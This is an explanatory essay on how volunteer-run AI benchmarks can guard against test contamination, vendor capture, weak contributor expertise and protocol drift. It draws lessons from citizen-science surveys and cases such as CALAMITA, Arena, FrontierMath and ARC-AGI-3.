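# How volunteer-run AI evaluations can guard against contamination and capture

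## What volunteer-run AI evaluations are, and why citizen science is a guide to them

A benchmark is a fixed procedure for scoring AI models. It consists of a set of questions or tasks, a way of marking the responses, and a rule that turns the marks into a number. Most of the models are large language models, programs that are trained on huge quantities of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks with software tools. Vendors, the companies that build or sell the models, quote benchmark scores when they release a new one. *BetterBench* (2024) notes that government testing programmes also use benchmarks.

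Volunteers do much of the work of evaluating AI. Mathematicians write problems at a workshop, linguists assemble tests of Italian, and members of the public vote on which of two answers they prefer. An evaluation is volunteer-run when such unpaid or independent contributors also decide the rules and publish the results. These evaluations are appealing because AI vendors take no part in them. Their results may still be unreliable, a problem ecologists and astronomers have also faced in their decades of working with volunteers.

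### From a question to a score

The smallest part of a benchmark is the item, a single question or task. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions at the edge of academic knowledge, has an item on how many paired tendons are supported by a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised the exam and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors must submit each item with the correct answer, an explanation of that answer, and their own name and institution. The correct answers form the answer key, which the models being tested should never have access to.

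Somebody then has to run the models. The harness is the software, instructions, tools and limits they use to do this. The exam's harness prompts a model to set out its reasoning and then give a final answer. A second language model compares that answer with the key, accepting a decimal where the key has the equivalent fraction. A model's score is the percentage of items it gets right, and a leaderboard is a table that ranks models by score.

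A score means little without a description of how the model was run, because choices in the harness can change it a lot. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians, most of them written around a three-day workshop in May 2026. In September the organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the set. It solved 90 questions with a code interpreter. Without one, it used up its budget on repeated web searches and solved 68. In the spring, however, the organisers had turned code execution off because the models available then did worse with it, starting brute-force computations that timed out. The number of attempts also matters. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions with one attempt at each, and 75 when it had twenty attempts at each and any one success counted.

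Some benchmarks have no answer key. On Arena, a website that began as a research project called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena compiles the votes into a leaderboard. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says this method has a constant supply of fresh questions, but that it needs a very large pool of voters and that the ranking can change depending on who votes.

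### Who works, who decides, who pays

Volunteers do four jobs in these evaluations. They write items, as the Leipzig mathematicians did, and judge answers, as Arena's visitors do. They run models, which takes computing time and some engineering. They also check one another's work. In Leipzig, every contributor could read every question alongside the models' answers, and the resulting discussions revealed errors, some of them major.

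None of these jobs gives a volunteer any power by itself. Someone can write a hundred items for a benchmark and have no say in which items count or which scores appear. So it helps to ask who does the work, who makes the decisions and who funds each project. A project is volunteer-run if its contributors make the decisions, and volunteer-supplied if they provide items, votes or labour but someone else governs it.

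Volunteers supply Arena's votes, and LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports 50 million of them. But a company decides what to do with the votes, and its money comes from investors and from AI labs that buy evaluations.

Volunteers also supplied the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, though some questions earned prize money. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the organisers had the final say on which questions to accept. They offered $5,000 for each of the fifty best questions and $500 for each of the next five hundred. That made 550 prizes for a public set of 2,500 questions, so most accepted questions earned their writers co-authorship of the paper but no cash.

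FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, fits neither description, because the people who wrote the problems were paid. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the benchmark and runs the tests. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, put the pay at $300 to $1,000 a problem, based on Epoch AI's job postings. OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

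Kaggle Community Benchmarks is harder to classify. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* (Aaron and Risdal, 2026) explains that users write the tasks, group them into benchmarks and generate the leaderboards, while the platform, which Google owns, gives them free access to models within a quota. Volunteers can therefore run an individual benchmark there, but the platform controls which models they can use and how often.

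CALAMITA, a benchmark for Italian, is the clearest volunteer-run case of the five. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how it works. Four senior academics, all on the steering board of the Italian Association for Computational Linguistics, started and chair it. More than 80 people from 31 institutions took part, including journalists, publishers and public-sector staff. Anyone could propose a "challenge", meaning a dataset with a way of scoring it, and the organisers accepted 22 of the 26 proposals. They asked for data originally in Italian, a feasible plan and a sound idea, but did not assess whether the task was novel or useful.

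Proposers submitted the data, a report, and a short form stating the prompt, the correct answers and the scoring method, but did not have to program anything. At least two of the organisers reviewed each report. A team of three master's students, three doctoral students and a postdoc then built every challenge into one open-source harness and ran the models on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, using computing time from public grants. They sent a draft leaderboard to the proposers, who flagged likely mistakes, and reran everything after the fixes. Nissim and colleagues consider the main lesson of the project to be this division of work, in which many people write the tests and one small group runs them all in the same way.

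Public money covered the computing, though the acknowledgments also list one project in partnership with Amazon Science. CALAMITA has since become an ongoing project. Basile (2025), in *Rolling Call for CALAMITA Challenge Proposals*, invites new challenges in four-month cycles and anticipates volunteer roles in running models and quality control. The chairs still decide which proposals go forward.

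The Leipzig benchmark is also volunteer-run. The mathematicians were not paid for their questions, three of their colleagues organised the event, and the Max Planck Institute that hosted them paid for the calls to the models.

### Citizen science

These projects resemble an older practice, citizen science. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from a 2016 United States law, which describes citizen science as an open collaboration in which people voluntarily take part in the scientific process, whether by framing questions, collecting or analysing data, or interpreting results. The law separately defines crowdsourcing as obtaining services, ideas or content through voluntary contributions from a group. Arena's voting looks more like crowdsourcing, and CALAMITA more like citizen science.

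Cottingham (2026) describes a typical ecological project in *Making Citizen Science Work for Everyone*. To understand how people in Sweden catch diseases from rodents, Frauke Ecke of the University of Helsinki and her team recruited householders to record each small wild rodent they saw indoors. The householders used an app called "Mouse in the House" to enter the date, place, species and weather, along with a photo. The team compared these sightings with weather records and disease statistics, and found that wet autumns drove bank voles into houses and that human cases followed one or two months later. Ecke says that a traditional field campaign could not have gathered so much data over so wide an area, and that not everyone would have let her team trap rodents in their house or garden.

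Ecke also lists the data's faults. A few people contributed a disproportionate share of the sightings, many named the wrong species, and nobody reported from places without year-round residents.

Householders did the collecting for Ecke's project and her team did the analysis. Judged by who makes the decisions, the project was volunteer-supplied, as is much of citizen science. This seldom troubles anyone, because the scientists in charge do not sell what they study.

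### The argument from analogy

Citizen science can serve as a guide if researchers have worked out the conditions under which volunteers produce sound data, and if volunteers' work on AI benchmarks resembles their work in citizen science. The conditions that make a citizen science survey trustworthy should then make a benchmark trustworthy too.

There is good evidence for the first premise, at least for some kinds of work. In one astronomy project, *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025), more than 2,500 volunteers made 97,000 classifications of radio sources. The early results match older findings that volunteers' collective accuracy approaches expert consensus once enough of them have classified an object independently. A householder naming a vole has no other classifications to compare with, so Ecke goes through the photos and tells participants what they saw. Citizen-science researchers have studied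 four conditions: whether contributors have the expertise for the task, whether the protocol stays the same over time, whether somebody validates the data, and whether the funders have a stake in the outcome.

The second premise holds better for some jobs than for others. Voting on two answers is a lot like classifying a galaxy, since many people can make the same kind of judgement and their individual errors can partly cancel. Running models through a shared harness is like following a survey protocol. The faults are similar too, as a voting pool that does not represent the public resembles Ecke's few prolific householders. Writing items fits poorly, because a survey volunteer reports something that is already there, while a mathematician in Leipzig invents a question and works out its answer alone. With no independent answers to average, an item's quality depends almost wholly on the writer's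 skill and on the checking afterwards.

An analogy can also fail because one side has something the other lacks. Citizen science and volunteer-run AI evaluations differ in this way on two points, both about the object under study.

### What birds do not do

Unlike a bird population, a language model can learn from the survey used to measure it. Language models train on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text may include any benchmark that anyone can download. This leads to contamination, in which information correlated with the answers reaches a model by some route other than the ability under test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* imagines a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. The scores barely change from run to run and every internal check comes back clean, but the top models turn out to be the ones whose training data included the site,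 so the benchmark has measured memory for particular solutions.

Having more volunteers judge the same galaxy independently makes its classification more reliable, but more volunteers cannot undo the leak of a test item. Benchmark organisers have had to find other protections. Humanity's Last Exam keeps a private set of questions, and its results table separates the models released after the other questions became public. CALAMITA now encourages proposers to deposit part of their data privately with the association.

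AI vendors can pay for evaluations of their own models, and they have strong reasons to care about the results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks an important lever for marketing, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) relays reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top a single benchmark, the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Ecological surveys can have interested funders too. A wind-farm developer, for example, might pay for a bird count and hope for few birds. But a vendor also makes the model being tested and can release a new version that scores better, which the developer cannot do with birds.

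The danger on this side is capture, which means that an evaluation's rules, access or reporting have come to serve the vendors it evaluates. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a firm that weighs the effort of shifting a benchmark's weights, which set how much each part counts, against the reward for a higher score. The return on extra effort grows with the reward per point and with how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design. The paper adds that in practice the choice of items may matter more than the weights. Independent testing of the most advanced models also depends on the goodwill of a few companies that grant access on their own terms, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats this dependence as an exposure to capture in its own right.

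Capture is more than a conflict of interest, which only requires that someone who could affect the result has a stake in it. One of CALAMITA's authors had helped build ANITA-8B, an Italian-tuned model that was among the four the project tested. That is a conflict of interest but not evidence of capture, and ANITA-8B scored below Meta's Llama model of the same size in six of eight categories in the published results.

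Contamination and capture both differ from honest error, which every volunteer project has. In Leipzig, a review assisted by a language model flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, and the authors then revised 12 questions and removed 3. They later corrected 4 more answers, 3 of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A model can lose points for a correct answer because of mistakes like these, but correcting the answer key fixes them. A contaminated question may already have a correct key, so the organisers have to replace the question with one the model has not seen. Capture can remain after both fixes, because a benchmark with correct answers and new questions still misleads if a vendor chooses which of its scores the public sees.

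## Contributor expertise: who can write and judge test questions

In a benchmark, expertise means accuracy on a particular task. Someone who can tell good Basque from bad may be unable to check a proof, and a mathematics professor can still write an ambiguous question. Organisers can rarely observe accuracy directly, so they often rely on credentials, experience or enthusiasm, which are only clues to how accurate someone will be.

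Two British bumblebee surveys show how weak these clues can be. Blooms for Bees asked gardeners to photograph and identify the bumblebees visiting their plants, and gave them an identification guide in an app. Most BeeWatch volunteers had a particular interest in bumblebees. Falk, Foster and colleagues (2019) compared the volunteers' identifications with experts' identifications of the same photographs in *Evaluating the ability of citizen scientists to identify bumblebee (Bombus) species*. The volunteers correctly identified fewer than half of the bees. The gardeners did markedly worse than the enthusiasts, although they too had chosen to take part and knew their own gardens.

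A volunteer who looks for faulty test questions can fail in two ways, by missing bad questions or by objecting to good ones. The gardeners made both kinds of mistake with one species, the garden bumblebee. They reported 474 sightings, of which experts confirmed 23. The experts also found 47 garden bumblebees that the gardeners had called something else. So the gardeners recognised a third of the garden bumblebees they photographed, but only 5% of their reported sightings were right.

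### How volunteers compare with professionals

In *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017) searched for every ecological study published before 2014 that compared volunteers' data with reference data, usually from professionals. They found 63 usable studies with 1,363 comparisons, on tasks such as counting a species and measuring nitrogen in water. Of 528 statistical tests, 62% found no significant difference between volunteers and professionals. Of 81 correlations, 51% were at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Of another 525 comparisons, which measured how often the two groups gave the same answer, 55% showed agreement at least 80% of the time.

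These are low standards, as Aceves-Bueno and colleagues acknowledge. A test on a small group can miss a real difference, and two people who are guessing will sometimes agree. On the other hand, most comparisons treat the professional as correct, so a professional's mistake counts against the volunteer. The studies also covered mainly short projects with few participants, so they may be a poor guide to large, long-running ones. The papers' abstracts were more positive than the results, with 73% describing the volunteers' data favourably.

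The review also found that training was associated with about 22 percentage points more agreement, and having an economic or health stake in the research with 68 points more. The second figure is too large to take at face value, because the model's coefficients add up to more than 150% agreement for trained volunteers with a stake in a marine survey. Still, it is plausible that having a stake increases agreement. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues suggest recruiting people who harvest mussels for a study of mussels, since they have a reason to get it right. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent would be people who will rely on a model's answers, not people who will profit from its score.

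Volunteers' accuracy depends heavily on the task. In *Data Reliability in a Citizen Science Protocol for Monitoring Stingless Bees*, volunteers monitoring flight activity at nests had more trouble seeing whether a bee was carrying pollen than seeing the bee itself. According to *Effects of Ecological Complexity on Student Identification Accuracy*, school students correctly identified 62% of the prey remains they found in pellets, an accuracy too low for working out what a predator eats. In New Zealand, the public sends in more than twice as many reports of invasive species as all other sources combined, but the public's rate of false alarms is substantially higher than professionals', according to *Citizen science is a vital partnership for invasive alien species management*. Some of those false alarms may come from people sensibly reporting anything suspicious.

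Reviewers of citizen science research are still fairly optimistic. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (2016) finds that many kinds of project can match or exceed professional accuracy with suitable methods. *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information* adds that harder tasks require more training and more supervision by professionals. This matters for AI because the useful test questions are increasingly hard.

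One of those methods is to ask several people the same question. On the website Snapshot Serengeti, more than 28,000 untrained volunteers named the animals in photographs from automatic cameras in a Tanzanian national park. An average of 27 people saw each photograph, and Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) took the most common answer in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. The pooled answers were right on 97.9% of a random sample of 3,829 images, while single experts were right on 96.6%.

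### What a majority vote adds

The gain from pooling follows from simple probability. Suppose five judges each choose between two answers, each is right with probability *p*, and none of them influences another. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

P = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four judges are right. At *p* = 0.7 the terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. At *p* = 0.4 it is right only about 32% of the time. Adding judges improves the result if they are right more often than wrong, and makes it worse if they are wrong more often than right.

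| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 85% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Mathematicians call this result Condorcet's jury theorem. The 50% threshold applies to a choice between two answers. When there are many possible answers, such as the 48 species and groups on the Serengeti site, the most common answer can be right even if fewer than half of the judges pick it, because the wrong votes are split among the other answers.

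The table's figures hold only if judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose a fifth of the questions contain a trap, and each judge has a 10% chance of answering those correctly and an 85% chance on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right 78% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more judges can't raise that above 80%, because nearly all of them get the trap questions wrong.

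Volunteers identifying animals in photographs from the Serengeti tended to fail on the same ones, because some photographs are harder than others. If five judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority answer should be right about 97% of the time. When Swanson and colleagues drew five votes at random for each image, the most common answer was right about 90% of the time, and it took around twenty votes to approach 98%. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, which are very rare in the data, accuracy stayed low even after thirty votes. When most volunteers chose the same species, their answer was almost always right, but when their votes were widely spread, it was right only 71% of the time. A project can therefore send only the disputed images to an expert.

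### Weighting judges by their record

A plain majority gives a careless judge as much say as a good one. If a project knows how accurate its judges are, it can do better by weighting their votes. For a choice between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, the method goes like this:

1. Give each judge some questions with known answers, and record the share *p* that they get right.
2. Turn that share into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, and one who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5.
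3. Take the natural logarithm of the odds as the judge's weight. The two judges get 2.20 and 0.41. A judge at 50%, no better than a coin, gets zero.
4. Add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the larger total.

The logarithm is there because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

Suppose the judge who is right 90% of the time votes for answer A, and four judges who are each right 60% of the time vote for B. B wins a plain majority by four to one. With weights, A wins by 2.20 to 1.62, and the chance that A is correct is 64%. Six of the weaker judges would have to agree on B to outvote the best judge. Over many questions, a plain majority of these five people would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the best judge alone.

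Weighting judges' votes based on check questions has its own problems. A judge who is right 70% of the time will get at least nine out of ten check questions right about 15% of the time, so a short test can badly overrate someone. A good record on giraffes is also weak evidence of skill at identifying aardwolves, which the Serengeti volunteers' pooled answers got right only half the time. And weighting can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

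### Volunteers as question writers

Writing a test question takes narrower expertise than judging answers. The writer picks the subject, can spend days on it, and needs to be right about only one question, while a judge has to assess answers on whatever subjects come up. People who would be poor judges of mathematics in general may therefore still write good mathematics questions.

In AI4Math, for example, Latin American students, from undergraduate to doctoral, wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish as part of a mentorship programme. Each problem needed a single well-defined answer and a worked solution, and the students reviewed one another's work. They then tested six models on the problems in Spanish and English. They did this without a large budget or help from an AI vendor.

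They also tried their problems on GPT-4 while writing, to judge difficulty and weed out trivial or badly posed ones. Filtering by a model is common, but it makes the writer's accuracy more important, because a model's answer seldom matches a wrong key. If five of 100 problems have a wrong answer in the key, and a model solves 60% of the other 95, dropping every problem on which the model matches the key leaves 38 sound problems and the five faulty ones. The share of faulty problems rises from 5% to almost 12%.

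MMTEB, a benchmark for embedding models, had a much larger pool of writers. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find other texts with a similar meaning. The open collaboration produced more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025). Contributors earned two points for adding a dataset, four more for each new language in it, and two for reviewing someone else's submission. Ten points earned an invitation to be a co-author, so a contributor could qualify by adding one dataset in two new languages.

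Points like these reward effort and don't measure whether the contributor knows the language. For that, MMTEB relied on checks of each task. At least one of the main contributors reviewed it, and submitters had to run two existing models on it. The organisers examined the task more closely if the models' scores were near chance, almost perfect or about the same as each other, and they consulted someone who knew the language when they could.

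MMTEB had plenty of people to write tasks but much less expertise to check them. Three contributors earned 664 of the 860 review points (77%) in the published table, and they can't have been fluent in more than a handful of the 250 languages. Their reviews and the trial runs would catch broken code or mismatched labels, but could easily miss an unnatural sentence in a language no reviewer read.

### Volunteers as judges

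*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who the judges were. This study from the Basque Country compared several training methods to find which produced the best Basque chatbot. The researchers set up their own arena, a voting site like Chatbot Arena, and opened it to any Basque speaker aged 14 or over. In 14 days, about 1,680 people made 12,890 judgements, or roughly eight each.

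Participants had to state their education and their level of Basque before they could vote. Most reported having at least a bachelor's degree and speaking Basque natively or very well. This information is useful, but it is self-reported. The arena also asked for separate verdicts on a reply's content and the quality of its Basque, with an overall verdict only if the two conflicted. Separating them makes sense because a fluent speaker can judge the Basque in every reply but is an expert on the content of only some.

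The organisers offered prizes for activity, which brought in more votes but also attracted people who voted carelessly to get more chances of winning. The accuracy of some of these votes was probably close to chance. Sainz and colleagues used automatic rules and manual review to find and ban the careless voters. They had also warned everyone that failing control questions would disqualify them from the prize draw.

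With no answer key, the only way to check the voters is to compare their ranking with another measure. The arena's ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.8 with their average scores on Basque benchmarks. It was closest to the results of several benchmarks that Basque speakers had written from scratch rather than translated from English. This is good evidence that the voters could tell weak models from strong ones. The test was fairly easy, however, because 18 of the 21 models were the team's own variants of Meta's Llama and some were far worse than others.

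The top of the table is less reassuring, because voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though Claude scored higher on every Basque benchmark used to test both. The voters may have been right, since people use chatbots for different things than a multiple-choice test measures, or they may have liked GPT-4o's style, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

### When the model knows more than the judge

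That ambiguity grows as models improve. Even the Leipzig mathematicians corrected some of their own answers to match a model's. Specialists can be wrong about their own questions, and an ordinary visitor choosing between two long answers to such a question has little to go on except how confident and clear each one sounds. When the wrong answer is more persuasive, voters may be right less than half the time, and adding more voters then makes the majority's choice less accurate.

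Weighting judges by their accuracy can't help in this case either, because someone has to know the correct answers to measure that accuracy.

Part of the solution is to choose questions whose answers are easier to check than to find. A volunteer who cannot factor a large number can still multiply the proposed factors together, and someone who cannot write a program can still run it against a set of tests. A question writer can also start from the answer, for example by multiplying two secret primes and asking for the factors. These methods let volunteers write and judge many mathematics and programming questions even when the models are much more capable than they are. They don't help with open-ended questions, such as whether a piece of advice is good.

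Even when a model knows more than volunteers in general, they can know things about their own town, language or job that a vendor's staff don't know and that the model's training text barely covers. The Basque study measured this kind of gap with BertaQA, a benchmark that has separate sets of questions on Basque culture and on global topics. Answering in Basque, Meta's largest Llama model in the study got 84% on the global questions and 54% on the local ones. GPT-4o got 91% and 75%. A Basque speaker with no technical training could have found mistakes in the local answers that an AI engineer in California would have missed.

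This advantage can shrink. After Sainz and colleagues trained the same Llama model on a large collection of Basque text, its score on the local questions rose from 54% to 78%, higher than GPT-4o's. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably know more. But models acquire local knowledge most easily when someone has written it down. It is harder for them to learn from text which benefits office answers its phone, or how a patient in a particular village will understand a doctor's phrase.

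Weval, a platform from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is an attempt to turn this kind of knowledge into tests. Contributors write prompts and list what a good response should or should not contain. Language models then grade responses against the list. For example, a midwife could list the warning signs that any answer to a certain question must mention, and the platform could apply her list to every new model without asking her again.

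As a question writer rather than a judge, the midwife only has to be right about a few requirements in her own work. She doesn't need broader medical knowledge than the model, or to read thousands of answers. But the grading model can't supply knowledge she leaves out. If her list only asks for advice that is "appropriate for the region", the grader has to interpret that phrase, and it may have no more information about the region than the model it is marking. If the list names the nearest clinic that treats emergencies at night, the grader has much less to infer.

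## Protocol drift: when the test changes and the scores seem to

Protocol drift is a change over time in how people gather or score data that readers can mistake for a change in the thing measured. Suppose the midwife's list stayed the same for years, but Weval replaced the model that grades answers against it with a stricter one. Chatbots tested after the change would score lower for answers of the same quality, and anyone reading the results in order would think that chatbots had become worse at advising pregnant women.

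Drift is easy to miss because scores also change for ordinary reasons. A new model may be better, and a model that takes the same test twice will usually get slightly different scores. This random noise has no direction, and it shrinks as organisers add items or repeat runs. Drift shifts all the later scores the same way, so collecting more data only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

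Organisers also revise their tests openly, for instance by fixing a faulty question and announcing the fix. This can move scores as much as an unannounced change, but readers can allow for it if the announcement accompanies the score. When someone quotes the new score next to an old one without mentioning the revision, the effect on readers is the same as drift.

### Volunteers who get better, and then worse

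The North American Breeding Bird Survey has dealt with this problem since 1966. Each volunteer drives a 24.5-mile route with 50 stops and spends three minutes at each one counting every bird seen or heard within a quarter of a mile. The protocol standardizes where and when volunteers count, but not how skilled they are. *Observer differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey* (Sauer, Peterjohn and Link, 1994) found differences between observers for half of the 369 species it examined. For many species, later observers tended to count more birds than earlier ones, so an analysis that ignored who was counting made population trends look better than they were.

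Individual volunteers change too. Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer (1996), in *First-Time Observer Effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, calculated each species' trend on each route with and without every observer's first year on that route. Leaving out the first years lowered the trend for 415 of 459 species, by an average of 1.8% a year. If first years were like any other, leaving them out would have raised the trend about as often as it lowered it.

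A small example shows why one poor year matters so much. Suppose a bird population never changes, and a volunteer counts 80 birds in the first year and 100 in each of the next four. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the counts, and here that line rises by about 4.6% a year. A bias of 1.8% a year could make a population look stable over twenty years when it had really fallen by about 30%. (Kendall and colleagues put the fall at 40%, but 1.8% a year compounds to 30%.)

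The survey's continental trends were distorted much less. Its standard analysis gives less weight to routes where observers come and go. With that weighting, dropping observers' first-year counts lowered the trend for 66% of 416 species, but the median change was only 0.28 percentage points a year. Analysts could make this correction because the survey had recorded who did each count, and they later built the first-year effect into their model.

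Kendall and colleagues couldn't say whether the volunteers had become better at identifying birds, quicker at counting them, or just familiar with the stops. Farr, Ngo and Olsen (2023), in *Evaluating Data Quality and Changes in Species Identification*, measured identification directly. They tested 49 volunteers in Salt Lake City before and after nine weeks of training, and the average share of songs and calls they identified rose from about 43% to 73%. The volunteers learned before the fieldwork began, and only those who scored at least 80% on the final test and passed a field assessment could act as observers. So the study shows how fast skill can change, but not that the change distorted the survey. If the same people had started counting in the first week, their records would probably have shown a false rise in bird diversity.

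Farr and colleagues also compared 283 counts by volunteers with 283 by professionals at the same places and times of the season. The professionals identified 11.4 species per count and the volunteers 10.0, mostly because the volunteers wrote down "unknown bird" far more often. If volunteers gradually replaced professionals in a survey, the riverbank would seem to lose one or two species.

Ageing lowers observers' counts. Farmer, Leonard and colleagues (2014) found in *Observer aging and long-term avian survey data quality* that observers over 50 in Ontario's bird atlas detected significantly fewer birds than observers under 40 for 13 of 43 species. Hearing loss explains some of this gap, which widened with pitch among nine species with high-pitched songs. One volunteer's counts may therefore rise for a year and then fall over the next thirty.

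Even a change in what observers write down can alter the counts. Sauer, Link and colleagues (2019) found in *Consistency counts* that on some routes in the southeastern United States, observers who noted the minute and distance band in which they detected each bird counted 10% fewer birds on average. The effect on the survey's trends was negligible because few routes used the new method, and the analysts knew which ones and could adjust for it.

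### What drifts in a benchmark

A saved copy of a model doesn't change, so drift in a benchmark comes from changes in how the model is tested. The items change when organisers delete faulty questions or replace easy ones. The prompt changes when someone adds a sentence about how to format the answer. Tools matter a great deal, as the Leipzig results with and without a code interpreter showed. The limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, matters too, because a model that reaches it may have to stop before it has an answer.

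The reliability of the connection to the model can also change. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest part of FrontierMath in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts. Epoch AI was short of time and sent those problems straight to scoring, which usually meant marking them wrong. If xAI had fixed its servers and changed nothing else, Grok 4 might have seemed to get better at mathematics.

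When a language model marks the answers, a newer judge may accept answers that the old one rejected. Organisers can easily undo this drift if they have saved the responses, by having the new judge mark all the old answers.

Votes are harder to correct. Suppose 60% of programmers prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of other visitors do. If programmers cast a fifth of the votes, A wins 48% of its contests with B. If a popular coding forum then links to the site and programmers cast half of the votes, A wins 52.5%. The two models have swapped places, although nobody has changed their mind and neither model has changed. The organisers could calculate separate results for the two groups, but only if they had asked voters whether they were programmers.

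### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need the first time they play. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model on the official leaderboard the same prompt and allowed no custom harness. According to the news site The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who might build a system around it.

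GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the complaint in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and condensed long conversations. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

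Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Sol, using the same harness, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. The new settings nearly tripled the public score, from 13.3% to OpenAI's 38.3%, but anyone who compared 38.3% with the leaderboard's 7.8% would think they had raised it about fivefold.

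In September ARC Prize reported results from two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter uses the vendor's features to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, are ARC Prize's figures as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

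| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Comparing scores within a column is fair because both models were tested with the same setup. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 7.6 points on the standard harness and by 0.1 on the adapter, where there was almost no room left to improve. Comparing across columns can make the new model look much better or much worse. Its 100% on the adapter is 37 points above its predecessor's 62.7% on the standard harness, while its 70.3% on the standard harness is 30 points below its predecessor's 99.9% on the adapter.

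ARC Prize has a written policy of labelling every result with its harness, because the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", but others soon repeated the scores without the labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the harness in that sentence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and that Constantin's own publication had printed it. That is a gain of 92 points, compared with 55 on the standard harness.

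Constantin's headline goes too far the other way, because a gain of 55 points on an unchanged harness must have come mainly from the model. But the harness also made a big difference. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, well above its best score on the standard harness.

Practice can also drift from a written rule. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 for any run on the semi-private games, but Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098. The cap may be left over from earlier, cheaper tests. Still, readers who relied on the policy would assume that Astra's run had cost no more than $10,000.

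### Who gets a second run

Correcting a benchmark can create drift as well as remove it. In the change log of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI records which models it reran after each change. Tier 4 has 50 exceptionally hard problems, 48 of them private, and a second version has since replaced the one in the log.

In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. It changed the version number to 1.1.0 and re-ran "a selection of recent, high-performing models". The other models kept their scores from the smaller budget, so part of the gap between old and new models on the leaderboard could come from the change in budget.

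In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two of the problems. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers without rerunning any models. It found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort had solved the problem.

The other problem had a mistake in its wording, so the models had answered the wrong question and their saved answers couldn't be used. Epoch AI corrected the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, but not to the others. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

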